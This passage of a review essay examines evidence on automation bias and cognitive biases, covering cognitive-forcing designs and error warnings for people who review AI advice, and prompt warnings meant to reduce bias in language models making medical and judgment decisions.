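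People who try to name biases find many of them. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 trainee doctors each presented one of their own cases and looked for biases in it. Every trainee found at least one, the average was 3.7 per case, and the group used 27 different labels. Anchoring was the most common, in 12 cases, and 11 trainees also reported gaps in their knowledge. The exercise may be good for discussion, but if every case yields a bias, finding one does little to explain what went wrong.

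Several biases may also contribute to a single mistake. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* assigns one cause to each misdiagnosis, drawing on the doctors' own reflections, but acknowledges that the causes may depend on one another. For example, an overconfident doctor may judge a patient by a stereotype, settle on a diagnosis too early and then misread the later tests. A warning about any one of these errors could be accurate but might come too late to help.

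Surgery has the same difficulty with labels. Aylmore, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, found 38 biases in 21 studies and no widely accepted way of classifying them, so a longer list would give reviewers more labels to disagree about. Only one of the studies identified biases with a validated tool. In another study that Aylmore and colleagues cite, reviewers attributed 38 of 182 adverse events (21%) to cognitive bias. Graber and colleagues found cognitive causes in 74% of cases, but their category also included faulty perception and inadequate knowledge.

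Experiments can at least show whether a particular bias affects a particular group. In a survey in Ireland, 73 surgeons received written cases with details meant to trigger anchoring, availability or confirmation bias, and the details made no significant difference to their decisions. In another experiment, orthopaedic surgeons received cases with an incorrect referral diagnosis, and confirmation bias appeared in 26% of their first diagnoses and 20% of their final ones. The researchers had chosen the misleading information themselves, so they had much less need to guess afterwards what had caused an error.

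### Checklists and alerts in ordinary work

Even an accurate warning is useful only if busy people read it. *Diagnostic Reboot* (Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues, 2021) tested a pocket card meant to encourage more analytic reasoning at a hospital in Illinois. Senior trainees cared for patients as usual for three months, then had the card for another three. The researchers asked them to use it for any patient whose diagnosis was still uncertain after 24 hours.

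The trainees recorded 25 such patients in the first period. In the second, they used the card on only seven, spending an average of 21 minutes on each. Most of those who answered a survey said they had thought of using it but didn't have time. Others said they had forgotten, had seen no suitable patients, or had gone through the process subconsciously.

| | Without the card (25 patients) | With the card (7 patients) |
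|---|---|---|
| New leading diagnosis | 52% | 86% |
| New diagnostic plan | 80% | 100% |
| New request for a specialist's opinion | 36% | 57% |

Seven patients are far too few to support these apparently large differences. After adjustment for age and gender, the proportions with a new diagnosis were 53% and 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A new diagnosis isn't necessarily a better one. One patient's "pneumonia" became "aspiration pneumonia", and another's "acute encephalopathy" became "multifactorial encephalopathy". The researchers did not measure whether the new diagnoses were correct.

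The study is more informative about how long the card takes. An emergency physician with ten patients would need three and a half hours to use it on all of them. Using the card only for uncertain diagnoses saves most of that time but leaves out patients whose doctors are confidently wrong. For example, the reviewer who accepted an AI's diagnosis of a kidney stone would not have used the card.

An automatic alert appears whether or not a doctor remembers it or feels uncertain. Its main risk is alert fatigue, in which people who see many irrelevant alerts start to dismiss them all. Marx and colleagues suggest alerts that prompt a pause or a team review for patients at higher risk. In their data, doctors made errors with 21% of patients who had a mental illness or cognitive impairment, such as dementia, and with 11% of the others.

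These figures imply that an alert for that group would have interrupted doctors for 145 of the 347 patients instead of all of them. But 115 of the 145 alerts (79%) would have been unnecessary because the patient had no diagnostic error, compared with 85% if every patient had triggered one. The targeted alert would also have missed 22 of the 52 patients with an error.

Hospitals can count how often doctors override an alert, meaning that they dismiss it or change nothing. The count is a reasonable measure of burden, but it doesn't show whether a doctor overrode an alert out of fatigue or because the patient was fine. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements From Patients*, two physicians reviewed clinicians' responses to alerts about patients' blood pressure. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the clinician had acted (kappa 0.96) and well on what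 the clinician had done (0.85). They agreed much less on the documented reasons for changing nothing (0.45), although they had already reviewed 100 patients' records together to define the categories.

A controlled trial is needed to show whether a warning led to better decisions, because override rates and records of use cannot. Marx and colleagues cite a trial in emergency care that randomly assigned groups instead of individuals. An AI tool produced a list of possible diagnoses for each patient, in effect a content-specific checklist, and the quality of diagnosis did not improve. The lists may have omitted the right diagnosis, or doctors may have ignored them or already thought of everything on them. The overall result doesn't show which explanation is correct, and each would call for a different remedy.

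## Experiments with people who review AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing, which had been used in medicine, to AI advice. In several earlier studies, people had accepted an AI's wrong answers even when it explained them, although many developers had hoped that explanations would help people catch mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people rarely work through each explanation and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general opinion of how good it is. A forcing procedure might make them examine each piece of advice.

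The researchers showed 199 American adults photographs of meals online. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, identifying the right ingredient for nine of every twelve meals. For the other three, it suggested replacing a different ingredient, as if it had not detected the main source of carbohydrate, such as the rice on a plate. Each participant used two designs, chosen at random.

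| Design | What the participant saw |
|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
| Explanation | The AI's suggestion at once, with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's stated confidence whenever it was unsure |
| On demand | The same suggestion and explanation, but only after clicking a button |
| Update | No suggestion until the participant had answered, then a chance to change the answer |
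| Wait | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the suggestion after 30 seconds |

The last three are forcing procedures. They contain no warning of any kind, since they don't mention bias or the possibility that the AI is wrong.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: participant followed it on the ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: participant picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
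| All meals: right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| All meals: right ingredient and best substitute | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient by a quarter. But people who never saw the AI did much better on the meals it got wrong, and forcing did not improve accuracy across all the meals. The three forcing procedures did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

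Under-reliance, meaning that people rejected correct advice, may explain why there was no overall gain. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the table implies that participants picked the right ingredient for about 72% of the meals with a correct suggestion when they saw the suggestion at once, and for about 67% with a forcing procedure. This 5-point loss is calculated from rounded averages and could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it nearly cancels the 19-point gain on the meals the AI got wrong, because three times as many meals had correct advice. Forcing would then improve overall accuracy only if the AI's error rate *p* was above about one in five (19*p* = 5(1 − *p*) gives *p* ≈ 0.21). With a more accurate AI, it would do more harm than good, at least if all errors are equally bad.

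Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strictest procedures only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That would solve the problem if someone could predict those cases. The AI's uncertainty is one clue, but it would not have helped the physician who accepted a kidney stone diagnosis that the AI gave with 96% confidence.

### Who benefits and who objects

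Participants found the forcing designs more complex than those that showed the suggestion immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance.

Relying mostly on correlations, Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. When the AI was wrong, people did better with the designs they trusted and liked less. This doesn't show that a design must be unpleasant to be effective, because someone who has just caught the AI making mistakes has a good reason to trust it less.

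The researchers also measured need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) and split the participants at the median. The first three rows below cover only the meals the AI got wrong.

| | High need for cognition, suggestion at once | High need for cognition, forcing | Low need for cognition, suggestion at once | Low need for cognition, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
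| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best substitute | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.75 | 3.44 | 3.73 | 3.86 |

People who enjoy thinking gained more, but the difference is clear only for the complete answer, where they gained 9 points and the others 3. On the ingredient alone, the gains were 21 and 17 points. The researchers tested each half of the participants separately, and a significant gain in only one half does not show that the gains differ. Still, the people who enjoy thinking were already much better at the task, so Buçinca and colleagues are right to worry that forcing could widen the gap. Oddly, only the people who enjoy thinking trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

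*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers another way to interpret these results. It proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefits, and that a forcing function changes that effort. Someone who has already worked out an answer, as in the update design, has done most of the checking and saves little effort by accepting the AI's answer blindly. On this view, an explanation can also help if it makes checking easier.

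*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises the more basic objection that forcing designs delay the AI's recommendation but then supply information only about that recommendation. A physician who has to wait 30 seconds for the AI to suggest "kidney stone" then reads why it might be a stone, but learns nothing about the aorta. The Berlin students had a similar problem when the right diagnosis was missing from their checklist.

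### Partial explanations and writing one's own reasons first

Later researchers have tried to build cognitive forcing into the advice itself. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and Tag gave people an AI's suggested solution with a full explanation, part of one, or none. The partial explanation was meant to make people work out the rest, so that they might notice a mistake. In one experiment, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, though the results varied with participants' need for cognition and the difficulty of the task.

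*AI help me think but for myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two AIs in an investment task. One recommended decisions, while the other, ExtendAI, responded to the reasons the user had already given, without making a recommendation. Each participant tried both. The study found that ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but the AI that recommended decisions took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas.

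That last finding is important for diagnosis because an AI that builds on the user's reasoning may be less likely to mention a possibility the user has missed, even though it gives the user less to accept blindly. If a physician writes a careful case for a kidney stone, for example, the AI might strengthen that case without suggesting another diagnosis.

It is also unclear how long any of these benefits last. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have mostly tested forcing in single sessions. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average. Someone who reviews AI output all day may learn to click through the extra step, as people seem to have done with the SLOW mnemonic.

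### Two kinds of question about an AI's plan

Reviewers increasingly have to judge long documents instead of single answers. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing procedures on this kind of review in an online experiment with 214 people. Participants did five writing tasks with an AI, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the AI produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans. One had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, and one had irrelevant steps.

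After a first look, participants went through one of four procedures:

- **Assumptions:** They chose a step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted in it.
- **What if:** They chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both:** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **None:** They clicked a button to proceed.

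Participants then wrote feedback on the AI's work. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when participants accepted a flawed plan in their feedback, and as under-reliance when they rejected a sound one.

Over-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question, and only the difference between these two groups was significant. Neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked a button. The experiment therefore suggests that the assumptions question works better than the what-if question, but not that either works better than asking no question. Asking both questions didn't significantly reduce over-reliance either, although participants rated that combination as the most helpful.

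The results show no sign of overcorrection. On the two sound plans, under-reliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with no question, but none of these differences was significant.

The assumptions question may also have had an unfair advantage. The researchers used an AI model to write assumptions for every step of every plan, and participants could choose from these. The what-if question used a standard template, so participants had to supply the information about each plan themselves. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the kind of critical thinking each question requires, but the cause could equally be that only the assumptions question came with help specific to the plan. To separate these explanations, they would need to offer ready-made answers to both questions or to neither.

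The raw and adjusted results also contradict each other. In the raw data, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group with both questions, the group with none and the what-if group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the order is exactly reversed, with accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both, 52% for none and 58% for what-if. Ghosh and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent and don't explain the reversal.

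The adjusted analysis also has people doing better on the flawed plans, although they did worse on them in the raw data. The simplest explanation is that the analysis swapped right and wrong answers. If so, the assumptions group would have the highest adjusted accuracy, at 67% against 48% with no question, and the evidence for forcing would be stronger than the raw comparison suggests. But this is a guess, and until somebody checks the coding, the adjusted figures shouldn't count for or against the procedure.

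### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning at the start takes almost no time, whereas a forcing procedure adds time to every case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. They also tested whether people pick up an AI's errors and repeat them once they no longer have its advice, an effect the two researchers had found in an earlier study.

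Participants imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. The first 60 pictures came with an AI's recommendation. The AI was right about 50 and wrong about the other 10, all of which had the same narrow 60–40 split. In the first experiment it misjudged every picture with 60% light cells, and in the other two every picture with 60% dark cells. Participants then classified another 25 pictures without the AI, including five of the kind it had always got wrong.

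The first experiment compared two ways of stating the AI's error rate. Before starting, 64 Spanish-speaking students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read neither. In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help to reduce human error. About half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help.

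The table gives the percentage of pictures that each group got wrong. The middle column covers the pictures with the opposite 60–40 split, where the AI was right. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| | AI on, and wrong | AI on, and right (60–40 pictures) | AI off, pictures it used to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
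| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3** | | | |
| General warning, with AI | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| No warning, with AI | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| General warning, never had AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

(In the last row, participants had no AI at any stage, so the columns show only how they did on the same pictures.)

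In the first experiment, the students who read "20% wrong" made less than half as many errors on the AI's bad recommendations as those who read no figure. This difference was significant only in the second half of the assisted phase, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more. The difference in errors between the two wordings, 13% against 20%, could be due to chance. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers emphasise the error rate over the accuracy rate, which seems sensible and takes no extra work, but their experiment doesn't establish that the wording matters.

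Surprisingly, the group whose average estimate of the AI's error rate was most accurate also followed its bad advice most often. These students had read no figure and guessed 22%, while the other two groups guessed 27% and 35%. The true rate was about 17%. The students who had read no figure therefore had a fair idea of how often the AI was wrong but didn't use it when they needed to. This resembles the finding that people who watched a training video became good at recognising biases without becoming much better at avoiding them.

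The general warning worked well in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third, at least while the AI was on (32% against 35%), even though the wording was the same and the recruitment was similar. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that measures stronger than a simple message may be needed.

After the AI was switched off in the third experiment, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias. But the error rates of the warned and unwarned groups, 15% and 24%, did not differ significantly. The warning may well have helped, and the second experiment supports that reading, but comparing each group with a third does not test the difference between them.

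The last three rows of the table also show that people with the AI made errors on about 6% of the 60 pictures on average, whether or not they had read the warning, while people without it made errors on about 3%. The AI prevented some errors on the difficult pictures it got right, where unassisted people made errors on 13%, but it caused more on the ones it got wrong. For this task, removing the AI would have reduced errors much more than warning people about it.

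These results don't show whether the "20% wrong" message helped more than the general warning, because the two messages never appeared in the same experiment. The "20% wrong" message removed more than half of the errors, while the general warning removed almost half in one experiment and hardly any in the next. However, the experiments with the two messages had different participants, and the AI misjudged different pictures.

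The warnings do not seem to have made people reject correct advice, since warned and unwarned people made similar numbers of errors when the AI was right (middle column). But this is a weak test. Anyone could see which colour was in the majority by looking carefully, so a suspicious participant had little reason to reject a correct recommendation. A physician who becomes suspicious of a correct diagnosis may have no such way to check it. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read an explicit warning about bias trusted a model less even though it was fair.

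Both messages describe the AI's failings but not the reader's, so neither is a bias-specific warning about over-reliance. The general warning is close to a generic warning, and the "20% wrong" message adds a fact about the system. A content-specific message might have told participants to count the cells whenever the colours were nearly balanced. It would probably have worked best, but only someone who already knew where the AI failed could have written it.

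### Physicians with deliberately wrong advice

Most of the people in these experiments had no training in the task or in judging AI, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the trial, held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

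According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
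|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The researchers conclude that wrong advice made the physicians worse by inducing automation bias. This is likely, given the other evidence, but the trial doesn't quite show it, because no group worked without the AI. On three cases, the second group both received bad advice and lacked the good advice that the first group had. Suppose physicians working alone would score about 62%. If the second group scored 85% on the three cases with good advice and ignored the bad advice on the other three, they would average 73%, which is what they did. An unassisted group, like the one in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, would have shown whether bad advice made physicians worse than no advice.

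Every group took the course, so the trial can't show whether training reduced over-reliance or made physicians too suspicious of good advice. It does show that a hospital can't count on a course to make its physicians perform as well with faulty advice as with sound advice. The course also took twenty hours, which is much more preparation than most reviewers are likely to get from a one-line warning on a screen.

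### What the EU AI Act requires

European law nevertheless relies considerably on awareness. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in healthcare. As Vicente and Matute summarise it, developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their strengths and limitations, interpret their output correctly, override it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on the AI too much.

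The last requirement amounts to a bias-specific warning written into law. It names one bias, automation bias, and places it in the reviewer.

The requirement does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Developers and regulators therefore have a year or more to find out what kind of awareness makes a difference.

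None of the experiments above tested a message about the reviewer's own tendency to over-rely on AI, so there is no direct evidence for or against the warning that Article 14 implies. The nearest evidence is discouraging. The students who had the best idea of the AI's error rate followed its bad advice most often. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 85% of the warned participants who received AI recommendations reported afterwards that they had noticed errors in them, yet as a group they accepted almost a third of the bad ones. A message about over-reliance would also have to overcome the bias blind spot.

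A developer could respond to Article 14 with a sentence in the user manual, a notice on every screen or a procedure that hides the AI's answer until reviewers have entered their own. The sentence is easy to forget, and the notice can cause alert fatigue. Only hiding the answer has reduced over-reliance in an experiment, and it did so without making anybody aware of a bias. It also seems the most likely to make the power to override useful, since a reviewer who has already written down a different diagnosis has at least one reason to override the AI.

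Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need. A regulator could start by asking developers to test reviewers on realistic cases and report how often they accept the system's wrong advice and how often they reject its correct advice. The second rate matters more as systems improve. If an AI is wrong in one case out of fifty, a measure that leads reviewers to catch half of its errors will lower accuracy if it also makes them reject 2% of its correct answers.

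## Experiments that warn AI models making decisions

Developers can also put a warning in an AI model's prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The model receives the full prompt every time, whereas a doctor may forget a checklist or click through it. Models are also cheap to test, so most of these experiments are much larger than the trials with doctors.

### A generic warning

In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (2024), Wang and Redelmeier tested AI models on short clinical cases involving ten biases. The models' recommendations showed human-like biases, which could be larger than those of practising clinicians. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025), they tested a generic warning by giving ten cases to an OpenAI model with and without the instruction "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning."

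With the warning, the model's answers were 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often. Yet overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and none of the biases disappeared.

According to Richard Glover's article *In the era of AI, cognitive biases are not exclusive to humans*, each of the ten cases had two versions, one presenting a bias and the other its inverse. Only 5% of the warned model's answers identified the right bias. The model discussed anchoring most often, in 16% of answers, although anchoring wasn't relevant to any of the cases.

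Of the five steps a doctor needs to correct an error, this warning helped the model with the first, but the model did not get past the second. It mentioned bias but rarely named the one affecting its recommendation, so it had little basis for changing that recommendation. It overused the word "anchoring", which was also the most common label when trainee doctors looked for biases in their own cases. Wang and Redelmeier did not test a warning that named the specific bias, so their experiment can't show whether naming it would have helped.

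A bias-specific warning can also go wrong by addressing a bias that the model doesn't have. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede (2024), in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, gave ChatGPT the cases from five earlier experiments on trainee doctors. In one, some cases contained distracting details. For example, a patient with stomach cancer took painkillers that can cause ulcers and had a father with a stomach ulcer. In another, the doctors had just read about a patient with a similar-looking disease. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses in these two experiments.

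| | Trainee doctors | ChatGPT (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| No distracting detail | 54% | 58% |
| Distracting detail at the beginning | 39% | 25% |
| Distracting detail at the end | 44% | 34% |
| Had not just seen a look-alike disease | 55% | 75% |
| Had just seen a look-alike disease | 39% | 75% |

Details in the case misled the model at least as much as they misled the doctors, but the earlier patient had no effect on it. A warning about availability bias, copied from a medical course, would not have helped here. However, the second experiment had only eight test cases, and the next experiment found that a different form of the same bias can affect a model.

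### Describing one bias at a time

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, tested bias-specific warnings on six models, all now several generations old. Their test, BiasMedQA, used 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam, with an added sentence that pointed to a wrong answer. The sentence had seven versions, each meant to trigger a different bias. One claimed that most colleagues favoured the wrong answer. Another said that the model had recently made the same diagnosis in a similar patient, and this lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 68%.

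Each warning described a bias and usually hinted at a remedy. The warning against frequency bias, the tendency to choose the most common diagnosis, said that this diagnosis isn't always right and told the model to consider all possibilities. The table shows average accuracy over the seven biases, calculated from results in an earlier version of the paper, *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024).

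| | No misleading sentence | Misleading sentence | Misleading sentence and warning | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73% | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 52% | 44% | 48% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 31% | 38% | 37% |
| PaLM 2 | 43% | 24% | 30% | 31% |
| Llama 2 70B | 36% | 16% | 22% | 34% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 33% | 23% | 24% | 5% |

Five of the six models gained between 4 and 7 points, although the earlier version of the paper describes the weaker models' gains as marginal. GPT-4 recovered the largest share of its loss mainly because it had lost the least. The warnings worked particularly well on frequency bias, where GPT-4 rose from 63% to 72%, Mixtral from 37% to 48% and GPT-3.5 from 27% to 37%.

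The warning about cultural bias was the least effective. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 performed about the same with it, and Mixtral did 3 points worse, though that could be due to chance. It was also one of the vaguest warnings, telling the model to be mindful of cultural biases without saying which way they might push the diagnosis, whereas the frequency warning gave the direction of the error.

Schmidgall and colleagues also showed the models two worked examples, one in which the bias had led to a wrong answer and one answered correctly despite the bias. GPT-4 then averaged 75% with a misleading sentence and 76% without one, so the bias almost vanished. But Mixtral and Llama 2 did worse with the examples than with no help (41% against 44% for Mixtral, and 12% against 16% for Llama 2). Some of these models may have struggled with long prompts.

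These results do not show whether the warnings caused overcorrection. For all six models, the reported accuracy on questions without a misleading sentence is identical to three decimal places with and without the warnings. The researchers evidently reused the original figures instead of testing the warnings on these questions.

Another problem is that the added sentence always suggested a wrong answer, so a model could improve its score by treating any suggested answer as wrong. In a hospital, colleagues who agree on a diagnosis are usually right, and a model that learned to discount them would make new errors. A fairer test would have the colleagues back the correct answer in most cases.

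There was also no group of questions with a generic warning. "Think carefully before you answer" might have produced some of the same gain.

### Naming the bias and nothing more

Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested a shorter warning called AwaRe ("awareness reminder"), which researchers had first used on people doing small online tasks. AwaRe names a bias without describing it, as in "Please answer the following question while being aware of order bias," so a developer has to know which bias to name. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 this reminder and had them compare pairs of answers to a question, as an AI judge does.

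| | GPT-3.5, no warning | GPT-3.5, AwaRe | GPT-4, no warning | GPT-4, AwaRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sided with the majority, whichever answer it favoured | 52% | 26% | 21% | 14% |
| Chose the same position after the answers swapped places | 24% | 24% | 15% | 15% |
| Chose whichever answer carried the label "You" | 8% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Preference for the longer answer (points above 50%) | 10 | 12 | 3 | −1 |

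Naming the bias was enough to halve the bandwagon effect in GPT-3.5 and reduce it by a third in GPT-4. It did not reduce order bias overall. GPT-4 chose the first-listed answer both times slightly less often but the second-listed answer both times slightly more often, so its total order bias did not fall.

One explanation is that the bandwagon trigger was a sentence, such as a claim that 80% of people preferred one answer. A model can connect the name of the bias to that sentence and give the sentence less weight. Order bias comes from the position of the answers, so there is no sentence to discount. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but another result fits it. When Sumita and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to answer as most people would, it followed the supposed majority on 96% of pairs, so instructions changed how it used that sentence, whether they reduced the bias or increased it.

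The scoring could have hidden overcorrection, because the first row counts only pairs in which the model sided with the majority both times. A model that opposed the majority every time would score zero, which the researchers treat as free of bias.

### A warning that seemed to do harm

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of bias in *CogBias*, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They sorted the biases into four families and wrote a different warning for each.

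| Family | Example of a trigger | Warning | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | News of a rival's success, before an estimate of a product's chances | Think carefully and use only objective facts | −4.4 |
| Information processing | The order of two answers | The order is random and irrelevant | −1.1 |
| Social | An ambiguous story that invites a stereotype | Avoid stereotypes and say "Unknown" if unsure | +5.9 |
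| Response | The order of options in an opinion poll | The options are in random order | +40.5 |

The baseline was the same question and trigger with no added instruction. Huang and colleagues also wrote prompts that encouraged each bias, such as by suggesting that the first items in a list deserve closer attention. They used those prompts only to study the models' internal activity, so the gains in the table are not measured against an artificially biased baseline.

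Each family of biases was tested with only one kind of warning, so the effect of using a generic or a bias-specific warning can't be separated from the nature of the bias. The bias-specific warnings seemed to help, except the one about the order of two answers, and the one generic warning, used for the judgment family, seemed to do harm. AwaRe had also failed against order bias.

The largest gain, 40.5 points on the poll questions, is also the least trustworthy, because the researchers both added the note about random order and shuffled the options in the warned version. Suppose a model always predicts that living standards will get better, and this option normally comes first. After the shuffle, it often comes second or third, so the model seems to favor the first position less even though its answer hasn't changed. Some or all of the gain may come from the shuffle. The researchers could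 have checked this by shuffling the options in both versions.

The gain on social bias has a simpler explanation. The correct answer to the ambiguous questions was that nobody could tell, and the warning included an instruction to say "Unknown" if unsure, which came close to giving the model the answer. A hospital might still want such an instruction, since the right response is often that the notes lack the information, but the gain is little evidence that the model had become less prone to stereotypes.

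The results for judgment are the clearest sign that a warning can backfire. The same generic instruction had very different effects across thirty biases. The table shows the five biases with the largest gains and the five with the largest losses, averaged over the three models.

| Bias | Accuracy without the warning | Accuracy with it | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overrating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
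| In-group bias (favouring one's own group) | 44.7% | 51.7% | +7.0 |
| Framing effect (being swayed by how the same facts are worded) | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Risk compensation (taking more risks when better protected) | 35.6% | 41.4% | +5.8 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 55.5% | 60.1% | +4.5 |
| Negativity bias (giving bad news too much weight) | 30.8% | 19.2% | −11.6 |
| Halo effect (letting one good quality colour the rest) | 57.9% | 44.6% | −13.4 |
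| Mental accounting (treating money differently by its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect (selling winning investments and keeping losing ones) | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction disrupted rules of thumb that work well in financial decisions, which would be a form of overcorrection. They may be right, but they measured accuracy as agreement with the answer the model gave when the trigger was absent, apparently without the warning. If the warning made a model more cautious about everything, its accuracy would fall even though its bias hadn't changed. For example, it might put a product's chance of success at 60% instead of 70%, with or without the trigger. To tell a backfire from a general shift, the researchers would need to warn the model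 on both versions of each question.

Some of the triggers also contain real evidence. In one question, a marketing manager has to estimate the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The trigger is the news that a rival has raised its market share by 25% with a similar line. A sensible manager might well raise the estimate a little in response.

Huang and colleagues then reduced bias by changing models' internal activity rather than their prompts. They calculated the average difference in a model's activity between prompts that encouraged a bias and prompts that discouraged it, and subtracted a multiple of this difference while the model was running. The method cut biased responses by 26–32%. It hardly affected Llama's performance on 25 other tests, but the version for judgment biases lowered Qwen's score by 19 points. Subtracting random directions reduced bias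 almost as much, so the method may work more by disturbing the model generally than by targeting its representation of a particular bias.

### Patients who insist on the wrong diagnosis

In the experiments so far, the misleading information came in a sentence or in the layout of the question. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, spread it through a conversation. They turned 1,273 medical exam questions into consultations between the model under test and a patient simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Some patients described their condition neutrally. Others believed a plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest, but didn't omit the facts that contradicted it. The model chose an answer after three rounds of conversation.

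Zuo and colleagues tried three instructions on the consultations with biased patients. They told the model to look for bias in what the patient said, to consider all relevant medical aspects, or to separate objective from subjective information before deciding.

| | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Look for bias | Consider everything | Separate the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 70.9% |
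| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 63.3% | 69.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 54.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 32.8% | 29.6% | 19.1% |
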